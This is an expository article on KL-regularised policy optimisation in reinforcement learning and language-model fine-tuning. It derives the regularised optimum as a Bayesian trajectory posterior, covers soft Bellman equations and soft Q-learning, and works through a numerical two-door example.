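# KL-Regularised Policy Optimisation as Posterior Inference, and When It Guarantees Improvement

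## What are a prior policy, a KL penalty and a posterior over trajectories?

KL-regularised policy optimisation is a method in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act from numerical rewards. It starts from an existing policy (a rule for choosing actions) and looks for a new policy that earns more reward without moving far from the old one. A penalty discourages large changes and grows with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Control engineers have used versions of the method to plan robot movements. Developers use it to fine-tune language models, with the pretrained model as the old policy and a reward based on human preferences or task success.

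The method comes with two mathematical claims. The first is that Bayes' rule, the formula for updating beliefs on evidence, gives the best policy under the penalty. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) argues this for language models. The second is that the new policy earns at least as much reward as the old one, not counting the penalty. *Trust-Region Twisted Policy Improvement* (2025) states both claims in a single theorem. Both depend on conditions, and stating those conditions requires some definitions.

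### Policies, trajectories and returns

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of acting step by step. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a) for the next state s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. The transition probabilities, also called the dynamics, are part of the environment. A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of taking each action a in each state s.

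A language model writing an answer fits this scheme. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the transition appends that token to the text. *Follow the Winners* (de Vries, Lawrence and Dai, 2026) studies agents in which the model acts on software. Their transitions are less simple because the software's replies, which the policy does not choose, also enter the text.

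A trajectory τ is one complete sequence of states and actions. Its probability is a product in which the policy and the dynamics take turns:

P(τ | π) = p(s₁) · π(a₁ | s₁) · p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · π(a₂ | s₂) · p(s₃ | s₂, a₂) · …

Changing the policy changes the π factors and leaves the p factors alone. The return R(τ) is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory, and J(π), the plain expected return, is the average of R(τ) over the trajectories that π produces. Many treatments also discount later rewards by a factor γ per step. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, points out that discounting amounts to a change in the dynamics, in which every action ends the episode with probability 1 − γ, so the formulas here leave it out. (Control engineers usually minimise costs. A cost is a reward with its sign flipped.)

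Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The right door gives a reward of 1. The left door leads to one of two endings, with a reward of 4 with probability 0.1 or a reward of 0 with probability 0.9. The prior policy π₀, the fixed policy from which the method starts, picks each door half the time.

The example has two versions. In the choice version, the policy picks the ending, so the 0.1 is part of the prior policy and a new policy can change it. In the chance version, the environment picks the ending, so no policy can change the 0.1. The versions can't be told apart from the prior's outcomes, which have the same probabilities in both: 0.5 for the right door, 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for the left door followed by 4, and 0.45 for the left door followed by 0. Both therefore have J(π₀) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.05 × 4 = 0.7. But the highest J any policy can achieve is 4 in the choice version and 1 in the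 chance version, where the left door is worth 0.4 on average.

### KL divergence and the regularised score

For two distributions q and p over the same outcomes, the KL divergence of q from p is

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(x) · log( q(x) / p(x) ).

The KL divergence KL(q‖p) is the average, over outcomes drawn from q, of the log of the ratio of the outcome's probability under q to its probability under p. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

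Suppose a new policy takes the right door with probability 0.9, where the prior has 0.5. Then

KL(π ‖ π₀) = 0.9 · ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats.

Todorov's *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* treats a sum of this kind as a penalty. In the doors example, the penalty is 0.588 each time the agent goes right, because its policy makes that action more likely than the prior did, and −1.609 each time it goes left. Over many episodes, the penalty averages 0.368 per episode. Since KL divergence is never negative, no policy can have a negative average penalty.

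The order of the arguments matters. Exchanging the two policies in the formula gives 0.511 instead of 0.368. A policy that always goes right has a divergence of ln 2 = 0.693 from the prior, but the divergence in the other direction is infinite, because the prior sometimes goes left and the always-right policy never does. With the prior as the second argument, the penalty is finite for dropping an action the prior takes and infinite for adding one it never takes. If there were a third door that the prior never opened, a policy that opened it even once in a million episodes would have an infinite penalty, because the formula would divide by zero inside the logarithm, and no finite reward behind that door could offset it. *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (Kappen, Gómez and Opper, 2009) uses this property by giving physically impossible movements zero probability under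 the prior, which excludes them from every solution with a finite objective value. The same property limits a learner, because the method can only reweight behaviour the prior already produces, however rarely.

The regularised score combines the expected return with the penalty:

F(π) = J(π) − β · E[ Σₜ KL( π(· | sₜ) ‖ π₀(· | sₜ) ) ].

The expectation E is over trajectories sampled from π, so each state is weighted by how often π visits it. The temperature β is the amount of reward subtracted for each nat of KL divergence. The regularised optimum, q*, is the policy that maximises F with the dynamics held fixed.

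Some papers write the penalty as a single divergence between two distributions over whole trajectories, which equals the step-by-step penalty. Every transition probability appears in both the numerator and the denominator of P(τ | π) / P(τ | π₀), so the dynamics cancel and only the policies' action probabilities remain. The trajectory-level objective in *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) and the step-by-step one in *Trust-Region Twisted Policy Improvement* therefore agree when both use the same environment, except that the latter fixes β at 1. If the prior gives every action equal probability, the divergence at a state equals the log of the number of actions minus the entropy (the randomness) of the new policy there. Levine works with this special case, called maximum entropy reinforcement learning.

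With β = 1, a few policies for the two doors compare as follows.

| Policy | Expected return J | Expected divergence | Score F |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prior, either version | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Right door with probability 0.9, endings as in the prior | 0.94 | 0.368 | 0.572 |
| Always the right door | 1 | 0.693 | 0.307 |
| Choice version: always left, always the ending worth 4 | 4 | 2.996 | 1.004 |
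| Chance version: always left | 0.4 | 0.693 | −0.293 |

A policy can have a higher return than the prior but a lower score. This is true of both policies that favour the right door, because at this penalty weight the KL penalty is larger than the extra reward. The policy that goes straight for the 4 scores higher than the prior, even though its KL divergence includes ln 2 from the choice of door and a further ln 10 from an ending that the prior picks one time in ten.

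The ranking depends on β. The policy that goes right nine times in ten overtakes the prior once β falls below about 0.65. At β = 0.1 the always-right policy scores higher than both, at 0.931. As β approaches zero, the return of the regularised optimum approaches the highest plain return achievable using only actions the prior allows. As β grows without limit, the penalty for departing from the prior outweighs any gain in return, and the optimum approaches the prior. These values of β are meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards, since multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing β by ten.

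### Bayes' rule and the trajectory posterior

Bayes' rule says how to revise probabilities when evidence arrives:

posterior = prior × likelihood / evidence.

The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before the observation. The likelihood is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true. The evidence is the overall probability of the observation, averaged over all hypotheses. Dividing by it makes the posterior probabilities add up to 1.

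The hypotheses here are trajectories. Suppose someone runs the prior policy on the two doors and reports only that the agent won something. The likelihood of that report is 1 for the right door, 1 for the left door followed by 4, and 0 for the left door followed by 0. The evidence is 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55. The posterior is then 0.5 / 0.55 = 0.909 for the right door and 0.05 / 0.55 = 0.091 for the ending worth 4. This ordinary conditioning moves probability towards trajectories with a higher return, but it doesn't favour a prize of 4 over a prize of 1, because the report is equally likely under both.

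To account for the size of the return, the literature defines a yes/no event, the optimality variable O, whose probability given a trajectory is proportional to exp(R/β). Nobody observes O; it is a device for using reward in Bayes' rule as if it were data. The exponential of a positive return exceeds 1 and so cannot be a probability, but Levine notes that subtracting the largest possible reward fixes this and changes nothing else. For the doors at β = 1, the returns 4, 1 and 0 then have likelihoods of 1, 0.050 and 0.018. At β = 10 the likelihoods are 1, 0.74 and 0.67, so O gives rather little information about which trajectory occurred. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a study of the risks of steering language models by conditioning them, likewise describes a stronger KL penalty as producing a more modest update.

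Conditioning the prior's trajectories on O gives the trajectory posterior:

P(τ | O) = P(τ | π₀) · exp(R(τ)/β) / Z.

Here Z, the evidence, is the average of exp(R/β) under the prior. The formula multiplies the prior by an exponential weight and then renormalises, which statisticians call tilting. In the choice version, the trajectory posterior is exactly the distribution that the regularised optimum produces, even though the formula contains no KL penalty or optimisation. In the chance version the two differ, because conditioning on O also shifts the odds of the ending, which no policy controls.

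### A short history

Levine traces the link between inference and control to Rudolf Kalman, who showed in 1960 that an algorithm for estimating the state of a linear system could also solve a control problem with quadratic costs.

Dayan and Hinton (1997), in *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, mapped a simple learning rule onto expectation-maximisation, a statistical procedure that alternates between inferring hidden quantities and refitting a model to them. This let them prove that, under certain circumstances, the rule raises the average return even when it takes large steps. In 2005, Kappen's *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems* expressed the best achievable value of the control objective as the logarithm of a weighted sum over paths, with noise in the role of temperature. In 2006, Todorov introduced MDPs in which the controller changes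 the transition probabilities directly and is penalised by their KL divergence from the uncontrolled values, which turns a hard nonlinear equation into a linear one. The same year, Toussaint and Storkey, in *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes*, used the reward itself, rather than its exponential, as the probability of a yes/no event, which turned the ordinary, unpenalised problem into maximising a likelihood.

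In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) assumed that drivers choose routes with probability proportional to exponentiated reward, and inferred the reward from more than 100,000 miles of taxi journeys around Pittsburgh. In *On Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning by Approximate Inference*, Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2012) observed that the discrete-time versions of Kappen's and Todorov's schemes assume the controller can produce any transitions the solution requires, which most controllers cannot do. They then extended the KL formulation to general MDPs. Levine's 2018 tutorial combined these approaches into one framework, control as inference, in which conditioning on optimality is exact when the dynamics are deterministic but needs a correction when they are random.

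## Why is the best KL-penalised policy a Bayesian posterior?

The regularised optimum is the same as the trajectory posterior, even though the first comes from maximising a score and the second from Bayes' rule. This is because the regularised score equals a constant minus the policy's KL divergence from the posterior. Since a KL divergence is never negative, no policy can score higher than the posterior.

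### The identity for a single decision

Take one decision. The policy picks option a with probability π(a), the prior picks it with probability π₀(a), and the reward is r(a). The regularised score is

F(π) = Σ π(a) · r(a) − β · Σ π(a) · log( π(a) / π₀(a) ).

Both sums weight each option by π(a), so they merge into one. Writing r(a) as β · log exp(r(a)/β) puts the reward inside the logarithm:

F(π) = −β · Σ π(a) · log( π(a) / [ π₀(a) · exp(r(a)/β) ] ).

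This is almost a KL divergence. The trouble is that the quantities in square brackets are not probabilities, because they add up to Z rather than to 1. Dividing them by Z gives a proper distribution, the tilted prior:

π*(a) = π₀(a) · exp(r(a)/β) / Z.

The square bracket therefore equals Z · π*(a). Substituting this and taking Z out of the logarithm leaves

**F(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).**

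The first term depends only on the prior, the reward and β, not on π. The second term is zero when π equals π* and negative for every other policy. So π* is the unique maximiser, the regularised optimum q*, and the best possible score is β log Z. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, stresses that the argument relies only on KL divergence being non-negative, and zero only for identical distributions. It uses no derivatives or search.

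In the choice version of the two-door example, the policy controls both the door and the ending, so it chooses among three options. At β = 1 the weights are 0.05 × e⁴ = 2.730 for the left door followed by 4, 0.45 × e⁰ = 0.450 for the left door followed by 0, and 0.5 × e¹ = 1.359 for the right door. They add up to Z = 4.539, and dividing by Z gives posterior probabilities of 0.601, 0.099 and 0.299. The expected return is 4 × 0.601 + 0.299 = 2.705, against 0.7 for the prior. The divergence from the prior is 1.192 nats, so the score is 2.705 − 1.192 = 1.513, which equals log Z.

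The identity holds for every policy, so it also accounts for the scores of the policies that are not optimal.

| Policy (choice version, β = 1) | Score F | KL from the policy to π* |
|---|---|---|
| The posterior π* | 1.513 | 0 |
| Always left, always the ending worth 4 | 1.004 | 0.508 |
| The prior | 0.7 | 0.813 |
| Right door with probability 0.9, endings as in the prior | 0.572 | 0.941 |
| Always the right door | 0.307 | 1.206 |

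In each row the two numbers add up to 1.513, apart from rounding. The second row also shows why the best policy is random even though one ending is clearly better than the others. Always going for the 4 incurs a penalty of 2.996 nats. The posterior's expected return is 1.295 lower than that policy's, but its penalty is 1.803 lower.

The identity is much older than its use in reinforcement learning. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021), a tutorial on guarantees for randomised predictors, credits the finite case to Kullback and the general case to Donsker and Varadhan, and names the formula after the latter two. Dymetman notes that it is also called the Gibbs variational principle in probability theory and the variational free energy principle in statistical physics, where −log Z corresponds to the free energy. The tilted distribution is also called the Gibbs distribution,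 Boltzmann distribution or softmax policy. According to Dymetman, researchers fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered these results independently. Recent papers still use different names for the identity. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) derives it for the trajectories of a search agent and cites Donsker and Varadhan's 1975 paper, while *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it at a single state as the Gibbs variational principle.

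### The same formula as Bayes' rule

The formula for π* already has the shape of prior × likelihood / evidence. The likelihood is that of the optimality variable O, with the largest available reward, c, subtracted to keep the probability at or below 1:

P(O = 1 | a) = exp( (r(a) − c) / β ).

*Optimization Algorithm for Feedback and Feedforward Policies towards Robot Control* (2021) defines its optimality variable in this way. Subtracting c multiplies every weight and Z by exp(−c/β), so the posterior doesn't change. It also lowers every policy's score by c, which leaves their order unchanged.

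Conditioning on O works like running the prior 1,000 times on the two doors and keeping each run with probability exp(R − 4), where R is the return. On average, 50 runs end with the 4, and we keep all of them. We keep about 25 of the 500 runs through the right door, since e⁻³ is 0.050, and about 8 of the 450 runs that end with nothing. These three groups make up 0.601, 0.299 and 0.099 of the roughly 83 runs we keep, which are the posterior probabilities found above. The fraction of all runs that we keep, about 83 in 1,000, is the probability of O under the prior.

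Other likelihoods would also give posteriors, so the exponential needs a justification. One justification is that it turns the sum of rewards along a trajectory into a product, which is how the probabilities of separate events combine. Levine uses this by giving each time step an optimality variable that is true with probability exp(r), so the probability that all of them are true is the exponential of the total return.

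The derivation also works backwards, which is a stronger reason to call the optimum a posterior. Conditioning the prior on an event with likelihood ℓ(a) gives the regularised optimum for the reward β · log ℓ(a). For this reward to equal r(a) up to a constant, ℓ(a) must be proportional to exp(r(a)/β). For example, conditioning on "the agent won something" corresponds to a reward of zero for winning and minus infinity for losing.

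The correspondence also runs from posterior to reward. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) starts from a target distribution and sets the reward to β times the log of the target's ratio to the prior. Z is then 1, and the tilted prior is the target. Calling the optimum a posterior therefore restricts it almost not at all, because a suitable reward can make it any distribution that gives positive probability to the same options as the prior.

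The shift by c needs care in problems with many steps. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that any bounded reward can be shifted without changing the optimal policy, which is true when all trajectories have the same length. If lengths vary, subtracting a constant at every step penalises long trajectories more than short ones. For example, if each step earns 1 and the policy decides when to stop, subtracting 1 per step makes every return zero and removes any reason to continue. Subtracting one constant from the total return avoids this problem, provided the total has an upper limit. If it has none, Levine suggests dropping O and treating exp(r/β) as a weight rather than a probability, so that it can exceed 1, which leaves the inference procedure unchanged.

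### The evidence, its lower bound and the gap

Dividing the identity by β and moving one term gives

log Z = F(π)/β + KL(π ‖ π*).

In Bayesian statistics, the left side is called the log evidence. The first term on the right is a lower bound on it, known in machine learning as the evidence lower bound (ELBO), because the second term, the gap, is never negative. A policy's regularised score is therefore the ELBO, up to the factor β. Statisticians maximise the ELBO to approximate a posterior they cannot compute, which they call variational inference. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* identifies KL-penalised fine-tuning with this procedure.

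*Trust-Region Twisted Policy Improvement* reaches the decomposition from the other end, starting with Bayes' rule and arriving at the penalty. For any single trajectory τ, the evidence P(O) equals P(O, τ) / P(τ | O). Since this holds for every trajectory, it survives taking logarithms and averaging over the trajectories of any policy q. Adding and subtracting log q(τ), where q(τ) is the probability of τ under q, splits the average in two:

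log P(O) = E[ log P(O, τ) − log q(τ) ] + E[ log q(τ) − log P(τ | O) ].

The second average is the KL divergence from q to the posterior. In the first, P(O, τ) is the prior probability of τ times the likelihood of O, so the average is the expected return divided by β, minus the KL divergence from q to the prior. (If the likelihood includes the shift, the constant c/β is subtracted from both sides.) Levine derives the bound from Jensen's inequality (the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms). This proves that the score cannot exceed the log evidence, but doesn't show how far below it the score falls.

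Z is a sum over every possible trajectory, which nobody can compute for a language model's answers, but a developer can estimate F from the policy's own samples. Since the left side is fixed, every increase in F/β closes the gap by the same amount, so training moves the policy towards the posterior even though Z is unknown. Without Z, however, the developer can't tell from F how much of the gap is left.

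The penalty measures the policy's divergence from the prior, and the gap measures its divergence from the posterior. The prior has a penalty of zero and a gap of 0.813, while the posterior has a penalty of 1.192 and a gap of zero.

The proof in *Trust-Region Twisted Policy Improvement* mistakenly assumes that q gives positive probability to every trajectory the prior can produce. The prior must instead give positive probability to every trajectory q can produce, as Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan state. The always-right policy violates the proof's condition because it never opens the left door, yet its score and gap are finite and add up correctly. A policy that kept all the prior's options and also opened a door with prior probability zero would satisfy the proof's condition, but its penalty would be infinite. The mistake doesn't affect the lemma's use, because with finite rewards the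 posterior and the prior allow the same trajectories.

### From one decision to whole trajectories

The derivation works for any set of options, so it also applies to whole trajectories, with the return R(τ) as the reward. The dynamics cancel in the KL divergence, so the penalty is still the sum of the divergences at each state, weighted by how often the policy visits that state.

In the choice version, under the posterior, the agent goes left with probability 0.701 and then picks the 4 with probability 0.858. The divergence is 0.083 nats at the doors and 1.584 nats at the choice of ending. The agent reaches the second choice only 70.1% of the time, so the total divergence is 0.083 + 0.701 × 1.584 = 1.192 nats, the same as for the single three-way decision.

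Whether a policy can produce the posterior depends on the environment. If transitions are deterministic and the starting state is fixed, the actions alone determine the trajectory. Any distribution over trajectories then breaks down into probabilities for the first action, for the second action given the first, and so on, and a policy can supply all of these. Levine explains in a footnote that where only one transition is possible, conditioning on O cannot change it. In the chance version, conditioning on O does change the transition probabilities, so no policy can produce the posterior.

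The posterior's action probabilities depend only on the current state, as a policy's must in an MDP, and not on the rest of the history. The return is a sum of rewards for individual states and actions, so the rewards already collected contribute the same factor to every continuation, and normalising cancels that factor. This also allows an algorithm to compute the posterior one action at a time.

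The starting state needs separate treatment when it varies, as a language model's prompts do. Conditioning on O across all prompts at once would shift probability towards prompts on which high rewards are easy to get, even though the policy doesn't choose its prompts. Applying the identity to each prompt separately, with its own Z and posterior, avoids this. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) defines the normalising constant this way, as a function of the prompt. It also notes that a model using tools has deterministic transitions only if the text so far determines what each tool returns.

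### What the temperature does

Halving or doubling β in the choice version changes the posterior a good deal.

| β | Left, then 4 | Left, then 0 | Right | Expected return | KL from the prior | Best score β log Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.973 | 0.003 | 0.024 | 3.916 | 2.800 | 2.516 |
| 1 | 0.601 | 0.099 | 0.299 | 2.705 | 1.192 | 1.513 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.274 | 0.501 | 1.401 | 0.203 | 0.994 |

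The posterior odds between any two trajectories are their prior odds times exp(Δ/β), where Δ is the difference in their returns. The prior odds of the 4 against the right door are 1 to 10, and its return is higher by 3. At β = 1 the multiplier is e³, about 20, which makes the 4 about twice as likely as the right door. Halving β squares the multiplier to about 403, and doubling β reduces it to its square root, about 4.5.

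The right door's probability is harder to guess. It falls from 0.5 to 0.299 at β = 1 but hardly moves at β = 2. Zhang writes the solution in a logarithmic form that explains this:

β · log( π*(a) / π₀(a) ) = r(a) − β log Z.

An option gains probability if its reward is above the best achievable score and loses probability if its reward is below it. At β = 1 the best achievable score is 1.513, so a door with reward 1 loses probability. At β = 2 the best achievable score is 0.994, so the same door gains probability very slightly.

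Each posterior also has the smallest divergence from the prior of any policy with the same expected return. For example, the posterior at β = 1 has an expected return of 2.705, and a policy with that return but a smaller divergence would score above the maximum of 1.513. Dymetman proves the general statement from the same identity. A developer can therefore set a target return, or a limit on the divergence from the prior, and look for the β that meets it.

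### The conditions

*KL-Regularized Policy Iteration for Adaptive LQR* (2026), which applies the identity to continuous control, states that it requires a finite Z and policies whose divergence from the prior and average absolute cost are both finite. Dymetman observes that Z is finite whenever the number of options is finite or the reward has an upper limit. Otherwise, Z can be infinite even when the prior's expected return is finite. Take again the policy that earns 1 per step and decides when to stop, and let the prior stop with probability one half at each step. A trajectory of n steps has prior probability 2⁻ⁿ, and the prior's expected return is 2. At β = 1, the terms of Z are (e/2)ⁿ, which grow without limit. There is then no best policy, because one that always stops after exactly n steps scores n × (1 − ln 2), or about 0.307n, which increases with n. Raising β above 1/ln 2, about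 1.44, makes Z finite, and a best policy exists again.

The posterior also gives zero probability to any output that has zero probability under the prior. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan study a model that mixes an old behaviour with a new one, in the idealised case where the two never produce the same output. They show that tilting by a finite reward can neither remove the old behaviour completely if the prior retains some of it, nor restore it if the prior has lost it completely.

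π* has the highest score of all policies, but it may not be available to a developer who can choose only from a restricted set, such as the policies that one neural network can represent. The identity still holds for each policy in the set, so the one with the highest score is the one with the smallest KL(π ‖ π*). If the set contained only the last four policies in the table of scores above, the best would be the one that always takes the 4, with a gap of 0.508. Zhang fits a policy to the logarithmic form by least squares, which recovers π* exactly when the network can represent it. Otherwise, least squares and direct maximisation of the score can produce different policies.

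## What is the soft Q-function, and how does it give the policy one step at a time?

The trajectory posterior assigns a probability to each complete trajectory, but an agent picks one action at a time and usually can't list every way the episode might continue. For each available action, it needs only the soft Q-function, Q(s, a), which is the best regularised score obtainable after taking action a in state s. Tilting the prior's action probabilities by Q(s, a) produces the regularised optimum q*.

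### Working backwards from the last step

No steps follow the last one, so choosing an action there is the single decision solved earlier, with r(s, a) as the reward. The best policy is the prior tilted by exp(r/β), and the best score, which is β times the log of the normalising constant, is called the soft value of the state, V(s).

One step earlier, an action earns its reward and leads to a next state s′, whose best remaining score V(s′) we now have. If the transition is random, the agent can expect the average of V(s′) over the possible next states. The value of the action is therefore

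Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[ V(s′) ].

The agent can act optimally in whichever state it reaches, so what remains is again a single decision, with Q(s, a) in place of the reward. The same identity then gives

V(s) = β · log Σₐ π₀(a | s) · exp( Q(s, a)/β )

q*(a | s) = π₀(a | s) · exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s))/β ).

Repeating this back to the first state gives the whole policy. These are the soft Bellman equations. They use the logarithm of a sum over actions, where the ordinary Bellman equations, for problems without a penalty, use a maximum. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, point out that Q(s, a) leaves out the penalty at s because that penalty doesn't depend on which action the agent draws. V(s) includes it. *PITA* (2025), a paper on steering language models as they generate text, gives the same induction and calls the result well established.

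The argument also shows how much any other policy loses. At each state, the identity says that a policy's average Q-value minus its penalty equals V(s) − β · KL(π ‖ q*). When we add this up along the policy's trajectories, the soft values of the later states cancel, which leaves

**F(π) = V(s₁) − β · E[ Σₜ KL( π(· | sₜ) ‖ q*(· | sₜ) ) ].**

No policy can therefore score above V(s₁), and only a policy that agrees with q* at every state it visits can reach it. Nothing in the derivation requires deterministic transitions, because Q averages V(s′) over the real dynamics. (Conditioning on O in a random environment replaces that average with the log of an average of exponentials, which is a different equation.)

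### The two doors, worked backwards

In the choice version at β = 1, the last decision is which ending to pick behind the left door. The prior picks the 4 with probability 0.1, so the soft value there is ln(0.1 × e⁴ + 0.9 × e⁰) = ln 6.360 = 1.850. The tilted policy picks the 4 with probability 5.460 / 6.360 = 0.858.

Opening the left door gives no immediate reward, so its soft Q-value is also 1.850, while the right door's is 1. The soft value at the doors is ln(0.5 × e^1.850 + 0.5 × e^1) = 1.513, and q* goes left with probability 0.5 × exp(1.850 − 1.513) = 0.701. Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives 0.701 × 0.858 = 0.601 for the ending worth 4, 0.099 for the ending worth 0, and 0.299 for the right door. These are the probabilities in the trajectory posterior, and 1.513 is the log Z computed earlier.

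The left door is the better choice even though its ordinary Q-value under the prior is only 0.4. The ordinary Q-value is the average reward if the agent goes on to choose the ending as the prior does, which misses the 4 nine times in ten. The soft Q-value is the average reward minus the penalty if the agent chooses the ending by q*, which is 3.434 − 1.584 = 1.850. Tilting by the ordinary value of 0.4 would send the agent left only 35% of the time. In the formula for F(π), the choice of ending accounts for 0.725 of the prior's shortfall of 0.813, even though the prior reaches that choice only half the time. The choice of door accounts for the other 0.088.

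The door probabilities also follow from Bayes' rule. Levine derives the soft Q-function from the "backward messages" used for inference in hidden Markov models. With deterministic transitions, exp(Q(s, a)/β) is proportional to the probability that O occurs if the agent takes action a and then follows the prior. In the earlier example of 1,000 runs, we kept about 58 of the 500 that went left and 25 of the 500 that went right, so the left door's share of the kept runs is 58 / 83, or about 0.70.

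### A soft maximum

V(s) is at least the prior's average Q-value, because following the prior at s earns that average with no penalty. The penalty is never negative, so V(s) is at most the Q-value of the best action, a*. Always taking a* incurs a penalty of β · log(1/π₀(a* | s)), so V(s) is below that Q-value by at most this penalty. Behind the left door at β = 1, V is between 4 − ln 10 ≈ 1.697 and 4.

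| β | Soft value behind the left door | Probability that q* goes left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.770 | above 0.999 |
| 0.5 | 2.850 | 0.976 |
| 1 | 1.850 | 0.701 |
| 2 | 0.988 | 0.499 |
| 10 | 0.480 | 0.487 |

The soft value approaches 4, the ordinary maximum, as β approaches zero, and 0.4, the prior's average, as β grows without limit. For large β, it exceeds the average by roughly the variance of the Q-values under the prior divided by 2β, so an action still gets some credit for a wide spread of outcomes that the agent can control.

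The two doors are equally good at a β of about 1.97. Above that, the KL penalty for improving the choice of ending is large enough to bring the left door's value below 1, so q* leans to the right. It leans only slightly, because a large β also keeps the policy close to the prior's even split.

### Tasks without a last step

Backward induction needs a last step to start from. For tasks that can go on for ever, the usual approach is to discount future rewards and penalties by a factor γ below 1 per step and to look for a Q-function that satisfies

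Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ β · log Σ π₀(a′ | s′) · exp( Q(s′, a′)/β ) ],

where the sum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The unknown function now appears on both sides, so it isn't obvious that a solution exists or that there is only one.

Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, give a short proof that the equation has at most one solution, which they credit to earlier work by Fox and colleagues. Suppose the largest difference between two candidate Q-functions, over all states and actions, is ε. Adding ε to every Q-value in a state adds exactly ε to its soft value, and raising a Q-value never lowers the soft value, so the candidates' soft values also differ by at most ε. The equation multiplies soft values by γ, so its right-hand sides differ by at most γε, which makes the operation a contraction. If both candidates were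 solutions, the operation would leave them unchanged, so ε could not exceed γε. Then ε must be zero, and the two candidates are the same.

When rewards are bounded, the same argument shows that we can compute the solution by starting with any bounded Q-function, substituting it into the right-hand side, and repeating with the result. At γ = 0.9, 44 rounds reduce the largest error by a factor of at least 100.

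Without discounting, a solution may not exist. For example, there is no solution at β = 1 for the earlier task, in which each step earns a reward of 1 and the episode stops with probability one half under the prior. With γ = 0.9, the same task has a solution, and its soft value is 3.49.

However, discounting breaks the exact match with the trajectory posterior even when transitions are deterministic, because the step-by-step penalties no longer add up to one divergence between trajectory distributions. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) notes that the two agree at γ = 1, the value it uses for language models.

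### Uniform priors and maximum entropy

With a uniform prior over n actions, the soft value becomes

V(s) = β · log Σₐ exp( Q(s, a)/β ) − β · log n.

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning drops the last term. It adds a bonus of β times the policy's entropy, whereas the KL version subtracts a penalty. Schulman and colleagues say that a uniform reference policy reproduces the entropy bonus "up to a constant". This constant changes the policy unless every trajectory involves the same number of decisions with the same number of options.

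The two doors show this, since going right involves one decision and going left involves two. Suppose the prior is uniform at both decisions and β = 1. With the KL penalty, the soft value behind the left door is 3.325, and q* goes left with probability 0.911. With the entropy bonus, the second decision adds a bonus of its own, so the soft value rises to 4.018, which is more than the best available reward, and the probability of going left rises to 0.953.

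For any prior, the KL penalty can be converted exactly into an entropy bonus by adding β · log π₀(a | s) to the reward. Levine uses this to argue that assuming a uniform prior loses no generality.

### Learning soft values from experience

All of these calculations use known rewards and transition probabilities. Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015), in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*, introduced G-learning for an agent that knows neither and must learn from what happens when it acts. The agent keeps a table of estimated Q-values. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in s′, it updates one entry:

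Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · β · log Σ π₀(a′ | s′) · exp( Q(s′, a′)/β ) ].

The bracket is the right-hand side of the soft Bellman equation, with the observed reward and next state in place of the averages. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves towards this value. (The paper uses costs instead of rewards, and its β is the inverse of the one here.) Suppose an agent in the choice version already has the correct values for the two endings but starts with an estimate of 0 for the left door. With α = 0.5 and no discounting, opening that door once moves the estimate to 0.925, and opening it again moves it to 1.387. With further openings, the estimate approaches 1.850.

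Fox and colleagues prove that the table converges to the solution if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. The agent doesn't have to follow q* while it learns, because the sum over a′ uses the prior's probabilities and so doesn't depend on which action the agent takes next.

Fox and colleagues wanted to correct a bias in ordinary Q-learning, which uses the highest estimated value in the next state. When estimates are noisy, the highest one is often high by luck. For example, if two actions are both worth 0 and each estimate is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, the higher estimate averages 0.5. The soft value with a uniform prior and β = 1 averages only 0.217. They therefore start with a strong KL penalty and weaken it as data accumulate, so the method ends up close to ordinary Q-learning. Their penalty is a temporary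 aid to estimation, whereas in fine-tuning it is usually part of the goal.

A table doesn't work for continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, because the sum over actions becomes an integral. Haarnoja and colleagues' version of soft Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network and estimates the integral from sampled actions. It trains the network to reduce the squared difference between Q(s, a) and the target r + γV(s′). Drawing actions directly from a distribution proportional to exp(Q/β) is also impractical, so a second network learns to generate them with approximately the right probabilities. In simulations with swimming and walking robots, the resulting policies explored better and were a useful starting point for learning new skills.

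Schulman and colleagues found that soft Q-learning is closely related to policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly to raise its score. When the agent collects its data with its current policy, the gradient of the soft Q-learning loss is the policy gradient of the regularised score plus a term that corrects the estimate of V.

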